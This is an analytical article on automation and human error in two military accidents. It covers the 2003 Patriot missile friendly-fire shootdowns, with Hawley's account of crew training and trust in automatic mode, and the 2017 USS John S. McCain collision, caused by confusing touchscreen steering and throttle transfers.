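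White had seen a missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art. The missile tore off the cockpit, and the rest of the jet fell into a lake. The radar displays showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and Riggs's sources described the crews as euphoric until they learned what they had hit. Hawley has never believed the crew knew for certain at the time that they had fired on an F/A-18.

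### Whom the inquiries blamed

The RAF board found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had complied with the rules of engagement. Central Command called the shot "perceived self-defense", found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

The findings on White's death took more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review. A spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible. He had earlier complained to Riggs that nobody had told Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

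The Army's board of inquiry had been less lenient, recommending that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to stop the engagement after launch, when a crew can still abort the missile in flight. The board thought the evidence available at the time was enough for him to do so. Central Command's announcement suggests that the recommendation was not followed.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. The people who judged the director knew that the track was false. His equipment and two batteries had indicated that it was real, and he worked in an organisation that taught crews to believe the equipment. Hawley's objection is strong against a reprimand for those last seconds, but weaker as a defence of the order that preceded them, since a tactical director ought to know whether his batteries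 are in automatic mode. But commanders had also given him a safeguard, keeping launchers on standby, that stopped working as soon as he readied them to fire. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, says that standby was a poor way to prevent automatic engagements.

### Two of 11, or three of 12

Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war depends on whether the F-16 incident is included. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, which gives a rate of 18 per cent (2 of 11). Including the F-16 incident raises it to 25 per cent (3 of 12).

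| What is counted | Friendly-fire cases | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, plus the F-16's attack on a battery | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Aircraft shot down by Patriot | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 | about 41,000 | 0.005% |

The 18 per cent figure measures the proportion of Patriot's shots that were mistakes, but the sample is tiny, and one shootdown fewer would have made it 10 per cent. The 25 per cent figure does not measure this, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot was the target and fired nothing. Hawley's later description of the 11 as "ballistic missile engagements" is slightly inaccurate, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

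The risk to a pilot on any one flight was very small, but nearly one in five Patriot engagements had been against friendly aircraft. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how this had happened.

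## How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

Hawley's team reported to Vane in October 2004, after months of reading the files of the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted the team to explain how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct again what the operators had done. In his 2007 report on the work, Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before the war.

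### A mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous missile system. Automatic mode was a much bigger step. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first warheads of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once the crew had permission to start, the computer ran the battle. This was reasonable because no friendly aircraft fly at that height and missing a warhead would do far more harm than wasting an interceptor. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and hostile objects share the airspace and are easier to confuse.

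The Safeguard story rests on one remembered conversation, but Hawley was well placed to hear it. He worked on Patriot's development studies from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in January 1984. Some officers already wanted automatic mode to be the normal setting, but the studies supported the view that the software was too brittle to use this way against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode at all. The mode stayed in the system because the logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

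### How the exception became the rule

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Engaging them requires more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, so crews switched to automatic against the Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard several stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the crews shot none down, and the Army came home very confident in the system.

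Over the next 12 years, trusting the machine became part of the crews' training. Hawley's 2007 report describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". That culture explains more of the 2003 incidents than the use of automatic mode does. Automatic mode launched the missiles at the F/A-18, but the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, based on a symbol they had learned to trust.

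The Army had evidence against that belief from a series of operational tests, which showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could. When tests did reveal human mistakes, officials tended to call them isolated training problems and promise to fix them later, but they rarely did.

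Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism. His team reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no discussion of supervisory control or the expertise it requires. The assessors kept checking displays and collecting questionnaires as though Patriot were still a manual system. They never mentioned the Vincennes, although their field had discussed that case widely. This admission makes Hawley's account more believable, because someone who only wanted to vindicate himself would have left it out.

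### Eight months to qualify

After 1991 the Army also staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Hawley does not say by how much, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimates how long it took to qualify for a console position and compares this with two similar jobs.

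| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Israeli figure includes time as an enlisted operator and a general officers' course, while the American figure counts only the Patriot part of an officer's basic training and time on the job. Still, more than half of the 19-week American enlisted course was on maintenance, which left about two months for learning to fight an air battle. Hawley and colleagues cite research that entry-level expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

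Crews had also practised a narrow range of tasks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported in July 2003 on a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre. According to the briefing, control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The article also shows how casually crews could use automation. In the F-16 incident, the soldiers had reportedly left the battery running automatically while they took cover.

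The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and the battalion command post. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

### The 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automated command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. He read the research on automation, concluded that the Army was heading for trouble, and told the people who developed Patriot's systems and training. He wrote a paper to support his case, but this had no effect, and the project ended late that year. After the 2003 shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the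 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

That claim is difficult to check because Hawley did not publish the 1992 version. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), uses later research and was written after the shootdowns. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) is better evidence because it describes work from 1992 and 1993. In it, Hawley warned that handing tasks to a computer can erode operators' awareness and skill, and that the harm often appears during critical events. He also proposed an inexpensive simulator for studying the problem.

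The 1994 report shows that Hawley had identified this kind of failure nearly ten years before it killed anyone. Hawley wrote that engagements allowed too little time for any approach but automation, and did not ask the Army to give it up.

### Batteries on their own

The Defense Science Board published the summary of its investigation in January 2005. Its task force examined the whole air defence system and reached much the same view of Patriot's crews and software as Hawley's team. It also found two problems that better-trained crews could not have solved by themselves.

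One problem was Mode 4, the system for identifying friendly aircraft. Its failures in exercises were well known before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. According to the Army's briefing, one cause was that too many queries overloaded aircraft transponders. The board wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe return corridors set up as additional protection for aircraft.

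The other problem was that Patriot batteries were isolated. The board judged that the communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors did not exist, though planners tended to assume that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes exchanged data and agreed about which track was which. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak, as it was for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

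In its briefing, the Army urged commanders to make every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode. But air defenders usually call a unit autonomous when it has lost contact with its headquarters, so the warning was probably about isolated batteries.

The board criticized Patriot itself for an operating philosophy that did not suit the war. Its procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were only a handful of missiles and many friendly aircraft.

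### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

When real targets are rare, even very accurate software can produce a large share of false alarms. The board's figures make it possible to work out how large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Patriot misread one coalition sortie in 10,000 as a missile and also detected all nine of the real missiles:

False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

False share of all alarms: 4.1 ÷ (9 + 4.1) = 0.31

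About four of every 13 missile alarms would be false even if the software handled 99.99 per cent of the sorties correctly. In the actual war, there were two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, and for an invented war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties.

| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | False share with 9 missiles | False share with 900 missiles |
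|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,500 (implied by the two shootdowns) | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

Software that deserves a crew's trust in the last column can be dangerous in the column before it. To bring the false share down to 1 per cent with only nine missiles, designers would have to limit errors to about one in 450,000 sorties. Crews who caught nine false alarms in ten would do as much good as a tenfold improvement in the software, which is why teaching them not to question the software was so harmful.

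The rate of one in 20,500 understates how often the software was wrong, because it counts only mistaken shots and crews saw many false missiles that they did not fire at. The F/A-18 case may not belong in the count if the track was a ghost caused by interference between radars. Sorties are also a crude unit, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others were visible to several. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely error to happen.

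### The case for automatic fire

The same board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles that crews engaged caused damage or deaths. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. But their short range left crews little time, and commanders wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

The argument for automation is even stronger in a mass attack, where Hawley considers too little trust in the machine a real danger. He says he does not oppose highly automated air defences.

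After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This caution carried its own risk, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and it did no harm only because Iraq launched no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

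Neither of Patriot's modes suited Iraq, where crews faced few missiles but had less than a minute's warning of each. Crews using semi-automatic mode risked letting a missile through, but in automatic mode the system could shoot down a friendly aircraft, as happened with Lieutenant White's. Patriot had no good setting in between, so commanders improvised one by putting the launchers on standby.

### What the Army changed

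The Army later built a proper version of that improvisation, a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. As Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal, Weapon Safe does what standby was supposed to do, without standby's drawbacks.

The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, modelled loosely on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The center would move firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van to a larger team with a better picture of the airspace. A larger team may also take longer to decide, and Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, far less than the roughly one minute that the RAF board found.

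New software, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. Crews prepared for its operational test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team watched them complete training events without reaching the required standard. In the test itself, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Test staff rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The request to release the software nevertheless reported that all was well with the system and mostly ignored the human errors.

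An administrative rule helps explain this. If an Army test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager must submit a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. But if the test reveals a fault in training, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which do not have to reply.

Hawley's team then ran a demonstration course for an operational Patriot unit, in which expert operators coached soldiers through difficult cases. It went well enough that the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, had concluded from a newer test that Patriot required expertise beyond "the current Army training standard".

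In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. Instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching soldiers how to question a track's classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other posts before becoming really proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined that phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied if someone was sitting at the console.

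### Patriot crews in 2025 and 2026

The Army may have stopped using automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (27 August 2026), a briefing for Congress, states that the system still has the mode but that the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly fire. If so, the Army has returned to its 1984 guidance. However, the briefing cites the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance and the publisher Janes, not the Army, for its description of the system. Its statement is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that semi-automatic mode cannot cope with ballistic missiles. Weapon Safe might explain the discrepancy, since it lets the computer prepare an engagement that a person then approves.

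In semi-automatic mode, according to the same briefing, the computer still classifies and identifies tracks and recommends what to do. Crews who gave up automatic mode would therefore still have to decide how far to trust the computer.

Crews are also busier now. *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) reported that General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element" in July 2025. Only 14 of the 15 battalions were available, and one had been in the Middle East for nearly 500 days. On 23 June that battalion had helped to defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, firing what the Pentagon described as part of the largest salvo of Patriot interceptors ever. That attack was much closer to what automatic mode was meant for than anything crews faced in 2003.

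Such deployments give soldiers experience that no simulator can, but they leave less time for structured training. An earlier GAO audit, covered in Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training*, found that late maintenance was interfering with training while over half the force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to go. The Army plans to add one battalion a year from fiscal 2029 to 2031, which will need experienced officers and instructors from the same stretched force.

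A comment by Chief Warrant Officer Noel Del Real, of the command responsible for air defence in the Middle East, partly answers Vane's question about vigilance. Del Real told Aviation Week that soldiers know they are the enemy's first target and go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". This is a senior soldier's description of morale, and nobody has measured it. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Crews under frequent attack may be less bored than those of 2003 but more tired.

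New equipment addresses the isolation that the Defense Science Board described. The board expected a successor, MEADS, to replace Patriot by about 2015, but it did not. The Army is instead adding a radar that covers all directions and a command network, IBCS, that combines data from many sensors and should help crews tell targets apart. Mingus said the two together would make 15 battalions as capable as about 30.

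Whether crews can use them well depends partly on how the Army develops and tests them. GAO (2025) found that the Army had not fully applied leading development practices to its air and missile defence programmes, and none of the efforts it reviewed used virtual models that engineers can update in real time. The Pentagon has also cut back the testing office that Gilmore once ran. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30.

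## The collision of USS John S. McCain in 2017

Shortly before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore a 28-foot-wide hole in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The collision was the US Navy's second fatal one that summer, after USS Fitzgerald's in June.

The crew of the McCain were trying to transfer control of the ship's speed from one sailor to another sitting beside him, and they transferred the steering as well without noticing. Unlike the Vincennes and Patriot crews, they did not have to identify an aircraft or decide whether to fire.

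Three official reports describe the collision. The US Navy published *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* on 1 November 2017, and Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its report in August 2019 and withheld parts of it at the Navy's request.

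### Five stations and two manual modes

Sailors could steer the McCain from five stations. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side at the Ship Control Console on the bridge. The helm normally controlled both steering and speed, but in difficult waters the lee helm could take over speed. The other three were a helm forward station, a bridge command and control station, and aft steering, an auxiliary station for emergencies. The stations ran on a touchscreen system that the Navy had installed about a year before the collision.

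Besides the autopilot, the system had two manual steering modes. In computer-assisted mode, the usual one, a sailor steered with a wheel or on a screen, and his orders went through the steering computer. In backup manual mode, he had to use a wheel, either at the helm or in aft steering, and analogue circuits carried his orders to the rudders, bypassing the computer.

Backup manual mode also removed a safeguard. It let any station take over steering without the agreement of the station that had it, which was normally required.

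The Navy and the Singaporean investigators appear to disagree about this rule, but their accounts can both be right. The Navy wrote that a transfer required a selection from a drop-down menu and "the Lee Helm's acceptance of the request". The Singaporean investigators wrote that the helm did not have to accept anything. The Navy also explained that in this mode control was on offer at every other station, so the sailor taking control could accept it himself without the agreement of the sailor losing it.

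The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered backup manual mode at 04:36, about 45 minutes before the trouble began. He often did so because he distrusted the new system, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by gCaptain. The system kept reporting steering problems, most of them false alarms, and by March 2017 his engineers were calling it "unstable". Backup manual mode relied less on software, so it seemed more cautious, but it also made it possible to lose control of the steering by accident.

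It was also easy to make a mistake with the engine controls. The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle, which a sailor adjusted with a slider on the screen. Crews normally kept the throttles "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both. When control of the throttles passed to another station, the system unlinked them, and the sailor taking over had to link them again.

He did this with a button on the screen. ProPublica journalists later rebuilt the console from the Navy's technical manual and photographs. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the manual never mentioned this button and did not fully explain how to split steering and speed between two stations in backup manual mode, as the crew tried to do.

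### Who was on the bridge

The Singapore Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The Navy has a team for such waters, the Sea and Anchor Detail, which adds sailors with extra qualifications in navigation and ship handling. On the McCain, it would have put a master helmsman and a qualified engineering lee helmsman at the console.

Sanchez planned to call the team at 06:00, about 40 minutes after the ship entered the busy channel. His navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all recommended calling it earlier. Naval Safety Command's later summary, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, explains that he wanted to give the crew more time to rest. The Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team well in advance.

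The two sailors at the console had little experience with it. The helmsman had enlisted in February 2017 and qualified for the position seven weeks before the collision. He later said the system had many functions he did not understand. The lee helmsman was on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser with very different steering controls. He had qualified eight weeks before the collision.

The night was moonless, and the ship was traveling at 20 knots to make up lost time, passing some vessels as close as 600 yards away. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system, but supervisors on the bridge called its display cluttered and "useless". The McCain was not broadcasting its own position.

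### From the order to the impact

The table follows the Navy's timeline. The middle column shows the state of the controls and the ship's movement, and the last column shows what the crew did and believed.

| Time | Controls and ship | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | The helm has steering and both throttles. The ship holds a course of 230° with 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder | Sanchez sees the helmsman struggling to do both jobs and orders the lee helm to take the throttles |
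| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes steering, in computer-assisted mode. The rudders move to the centre | Everyone thinks the helm still has steering |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the port throttle | The transfer of speed control has begun |
| 05:21 | The ship is turning left and the tanker is 582 yards away | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, and an announcement sends sailors to aft steering |
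| 05:21:13 | Standby steering units take over, first on the port rudder and two seconds later on the starboard | The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, is trying to get round a supposed fault |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the starboard throttle. The throttles are unlinked | Sanchez orders 10 knots a second later |
| 05:22:07 | The order to the port shaft drops from 87 to 44 revolutions a minute. The starboard order stays at 87 | The bridge team thinks both shafts are slowing |
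| 05:22:45 | The ship is still making more than 15 knots | The executive officer warns that it is slowing too little, and Sanchez orders 5 knots |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control in backup manual mode | The conning officer has just ordered right rudder |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes steering back | |
| 05:23:24 | The throttles match at last | |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | |
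| 05:23:44 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn, on a course of 177° | |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits the port side | |

### A loss of steering that had not occurred

Investigators disagree about whether the captain's order was unusual. The Navy called it "an abnormal operating condition", while the Singaporean bureau considered it normal for a captain to split the two jobs in heavy traffic. But nobody had planned it or discussed it at the previous afternoon's briefing, and the NTSB criticised the decision to rearrange critical controls so close to other ships.

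Investigators did not establish exactly how control of the steering passed from the helm to the lee helm. The NTSB judged that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it without any action at the helm. Four sailors handled the console's controls between the captain's order and the moments before the collision.

Even the Navy's report is inconsistent about the order. Its narrative states that Sanchez wanted only speed control moved, but its findings on leadership fault the supervisors for not ordering steering moved to the lee helm, as though that would have carried out his order.

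The transfer looked like a breakdown to the helmsman, who tested the wheel and found that it did nothing. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current, and once the rudders centred, the ship drifted left. The lee helmsman's station now controlled the steering, but he had been told to take only the throttles. The lee helmsman probably had little reason to check which station was steering, and a centred rudder would not have looked alarming.

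Nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed. The crew first switched to the standby steering units, which could not help because the original ones were working. They needed to know which station had control of the steering.

Pressing a large red button on the console, the emergency override to manual, would have returned control to the helm. The NTSB concluded that doing so when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision. Paradies (2019), an accident-investigation consultant, noted that pressing the button was the first step in the procedure for a loss of steering. But Professional Mariner reported that the crew believed it would send control to aft steering.

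Their mistake is easier to understand because aft steering had a button with the same name, and pressing that one did give control to aft steering. Each button seems to have given control to the station where a sailor pressed it, which is sensible but isn't obvious from the name.

### One throttle of two

The lee helm station gained control of the throttles one at a time, 77 seconds apart. When Sanchez ordered 10 knots, the lee helmsman moved a slider that then controlled only the port shaft. The starboard shaft stayed at the setting for 20 knots for another 68 seconds. The greater thrust on the right made the ship turn left faster.

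The lee helmsman's screen would have shown one slider lower than the other, and the linking button unchecked. He did not recognise that the throttles had separated, and the NTSB found that nobody else was monitoring how he carried out his orders. The executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as fast as it should, but did not identify the cause. Sanchez responded by ordering an even lower speed, which did not correct the mismatch.

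The courses in the Navy's timeline allow a rough estimate of how much the throttles mattered. Between 05:21:00 and 05:22:04, for example, the course changed from 228.7° to 216.1°, or about 0.2 degrees a second.

| Period | What was acting on the ship | Turn to the left | Average rate (degrees a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21:00 to 05:22:04 | Rudders centred, equal thrust | 12.6° | 0.20 |
| 05:22:04 to 05:23:00 | Rudders centred, port shaft slowed from 05:22:07 | 21.6° | 0.39 |
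| 05:23:00 to 05:23:24 | Unequal thrust, steering passing between aft steering and the helm | 11.7° | 0.49 |
| 05:23:24 to 05:23:44 | Throttles matched, right rudder taking effect | 5.8° | 0.29 |

The rate of turn roughly doubled after the lee helmsman slowed the port shaft. At the initial rate, the ship would have turned about 32 degrees by 05:23:44, but it turned nearly 52. The throttles caused only part of the difference, because a ship that has started to swing tends to keep swinging. Still, the accidental transfer of steering began a fairly gentle turn, and the unlinked throttles made it much sharper.

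### Aft steering and the brief turn the wrong way

At 05:23:00, with the tanker 368 yards away, the conning officer ordered right rudder, which would have turned the ship away. One second later aft steering took control, and within the next half-minute the rudders swung 33 degrees to the left.

The accounts explain this movement differently. The Navy wrote that the indicator on the aft console already stood at 33 degrees left and that the sailor there failed to check it before taking over, so the wheel position on his console became the rudder order as soon as he had control. According to the Singaporean report, aft steering deliberately turned the rudders left to test them, then did not centre them before changing modes. The NTSB called the movement inadvertent, which fits the Navy's version better.

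They also differ on when the rudders moved left. The Singaporean bureau puts this at aft steering's second takeover, at 05:23:27. But the ship was turning fastest before the impact at 05:23:24 and had almost stopped turning by 05:23:44, which would be surprising if the rudders had swung hard left in between. The first takeover fits the recorded courses better.

Steering control shifted three times in 26 seconds. The Singaporean investigators thought the repeated transfers had probably left the bridge crew unsure who was steering, even though the sailors at the two ends of the ship were talking over headsets. The Naval Safety Command bulletin *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the problem as confusion about "who had control of what".

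The Washington Examiner's "30 seconds" reported the NTSB's view that the destroyer could have avoided the tanker until about half a minute before impact. The brief use of left rudder therefore took up some of the last seconds in which a right turn could have worked.

### What the tanker's master could see

The tanker was heading for Singapore at about 9.5 knots, and several faster ships were overtaking it. Its master, who had about four years' experience in command, saw the destroyer coming up on his right. The rules for preventing collisions require the overtaking ship to keep clear, so he held his course and speed.

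The McCain did not appear on his automatic identification display, and he failed to get a radar track on it. When it began to turn towards him, he thought the turn was a deliberate attempt to pass ahead. "Good crossing action, in the middle of a channel", he told his bridge team sarcastically. He thought a warship would be fast enough to get clear.

The tanker's voyage recorder captured the master trying to call the destroyer at 05:21:17 on channel 20, which Singapore's pilots use, but it recorded no reply. This contradicts the Navy's statement that neither ship had tried to contact the other by radio. At about 05:22 the McCain's crew switched on two red lights, one above the other, the signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre normally. They made no radio announcement, although Sanchez's standing orders required one after a steering failure. Neither ship sounded the five short blasts that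 signal danger.

The tanker had three people on its bridge team, though its company's rules called for five. Its master ordered half speed at 05:23:44, 14 seconds before impact. The Singaporean bureau thought that stopping might have given him time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. When the bureau put another mariner through the same situation in a simulator, he also slowed down rather than turning, but he ordered his engines full astern.

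The NTSB was more lenient toward the master, finding that he could not reasonably have known of the danger until it was too late and that more people on his bridge would probably not have changed the outcome. This seems fair, because the overtaking had looked normal until about two minutes before impact.

### The safety board's findings

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's failure to supervise the ship's operations effectively, which left the crew undertrained and the procedures on the bridge inadequate.

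It named several contributing factors. The bridge team lost awareness of the situation around the ship and did not follow the emergency procedures for a loss of steering, which included warning nearby traffic. The crew was also steering in backup manual mode, which "allowed for an unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

The board did not mention the touchscreens in that statement, but in its 27 findings, which PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints, it concluded that the design of the touchscreen steering and thrust controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". It found no fault in the equipment's electrical, mechanical or hydraulic parts, and steering was available throughout.

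The board's reasoning about the design partly concerned the throttles. Naval Technology reported that a sailor can see and feel whether a pair of mechanical levers is linked. On the McCain's screen, he had to notice a button and two sliders. The board also recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, which would restore the safeguard on transfers.

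The written procedures on the bridge did not describe the steps for transferring control from one station to another, so a sailor who forgot his training had nothing to look up. The training also did not ensure that a watch team could carry out such a transfer. According to the Navy, even the senior officer responsible for these training standards did not understand the procedure for transferring steering.

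The board found that the bridge team, and the lee helmsman in particular, were acutely tired, which impaired their awareness and their response to the supposed emergency. The Navy's traditional rota of five hours on watch and ten off contributed to fatigue across the fleet. The cycle lasts 15 hours, so sailors never settle into a regular time for sleep. A sailor who starts a watch at 02:00 starts the next at 17:00 and the one after that at 08:00 the following day.

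The effects of the design and the training are hard to separate. One sailor misunderstood the override button, another missed the unlinked throttles, and a third overlooked the rudder order in aft steering. Three different mistakes with the same system suggest that its design made mistakes easy. But all three sailors worked on a ship that trained its crew badly, and a well-drilled team might have avoided all these errors. There is good evidence that the design made errors more likely, but not enough to show that it was the main cause.

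### How the Navy first explained it

The Navy's 2017 account focused on the crew and their captain. It attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The formal causes it listed were a loss of situational awareness after mistakes with the controls, a failure to follow the nautical rules of the road, and sailors' poor knowledge of the steering and propulsion systems.

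The report called a captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute" and said that many of the decisions that led to the accident resulted from Sanchez's poor judgement. It also blamed the crew's lack of preparation and said that no single person bore full responsibility.

The report described most of the mechanism. It explained that backup manual mode let other stations take over steering, that the throttles were not linked, and that sailors from the Antietam had learned on different equipment. But it treated the design as a given that the crew should have mastered. It grouped its findings under training, seamanship and navigation, and leadership and culture, with no heading for the equipment. Paradies (2017) criticised the Navy within days for failing to identify the human-factors problem.

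The day after the collision report came out, however, the Navy released a wider review in which it did criticise the layout of the touchscreen controls. The US Navy's *Navy Releases Results of the Comprehensive Review of Surface Force Incidents* (2017) announced the review.

The NTSB used largely the same events but asked why the crew had been poorly prepared. Sanchez, the captain, can be blamed for putting untrained sailors at the console, but he did not write the technical manual, choose the touchscreens or set the Navy's rules on watch hours. The board's explanation also accounts for more of the sequence of events. Overconfidence may explain why Sanchez delayed the Sea and Anchor Detail, but not why a sailor took control of the steering without knowing it.

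The commanding officer's decisions still contributed to the collision. He did not bring in the specialist team when three officers advised it, and he split the controls in close traffic without preparing the crew. The NTSB counted the bridge team's failures as contributing factors.

The Navy responded to the board's report by thanking the board and pointing to more than 100 reforms already under way (Navy Times, *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision*, 2019). In a later summary, Naval Safety Command lists the design of the bridge system, fatigue, the Navy's oversight and decisions on the bridge among the failures. It also warns that ships across the fleet carry different versions of the same controls, so a sailor qualified on one version may be unable to operate another safely.

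## How the McCain's touchscreen controls were bought and redesigned

The console on the McCain's bridge came out of a plan from the early 2000s to run destroyers with fewer people. Crews account for up to 40 per cent of a ship's lifetime cost, according to a 2018 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. A dozen or more sailors could crowd a destroyer's bridge.

Between 2003 and 2005 the Navy sought approval to develop a bridge that three people could run, according to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the wider review that followed that year's collisions. It would combine radar, electronic charts and the positions that other ships broadcast, and let an officer steer while looking out of the window. According to ProPublica's 2019 investigation "The Navy Installed Touch-Screen Steering Systems to Save Money", republished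 by gCaptain, the Navy announced a first contract with Northrop Grumman in July 2008, worth just under $7 million, for what became the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. Three years later USS John Paul Jones was the first destroyer to sail with it. By then the Navy had committed almost half a billion dollars to putting the system on more than 60 destroyers.

In 2013 the Navy went back to larger watch teams than the system was designed for, but it sent no revised guidance to Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains its ships. The McCain received the system in 2016, and the documents and training that came with the new bridges still assumed a very small team. When the reviewers asked crews where they could learn how the equipment was meant to work together, nobody could name a source.

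### Who checked the design

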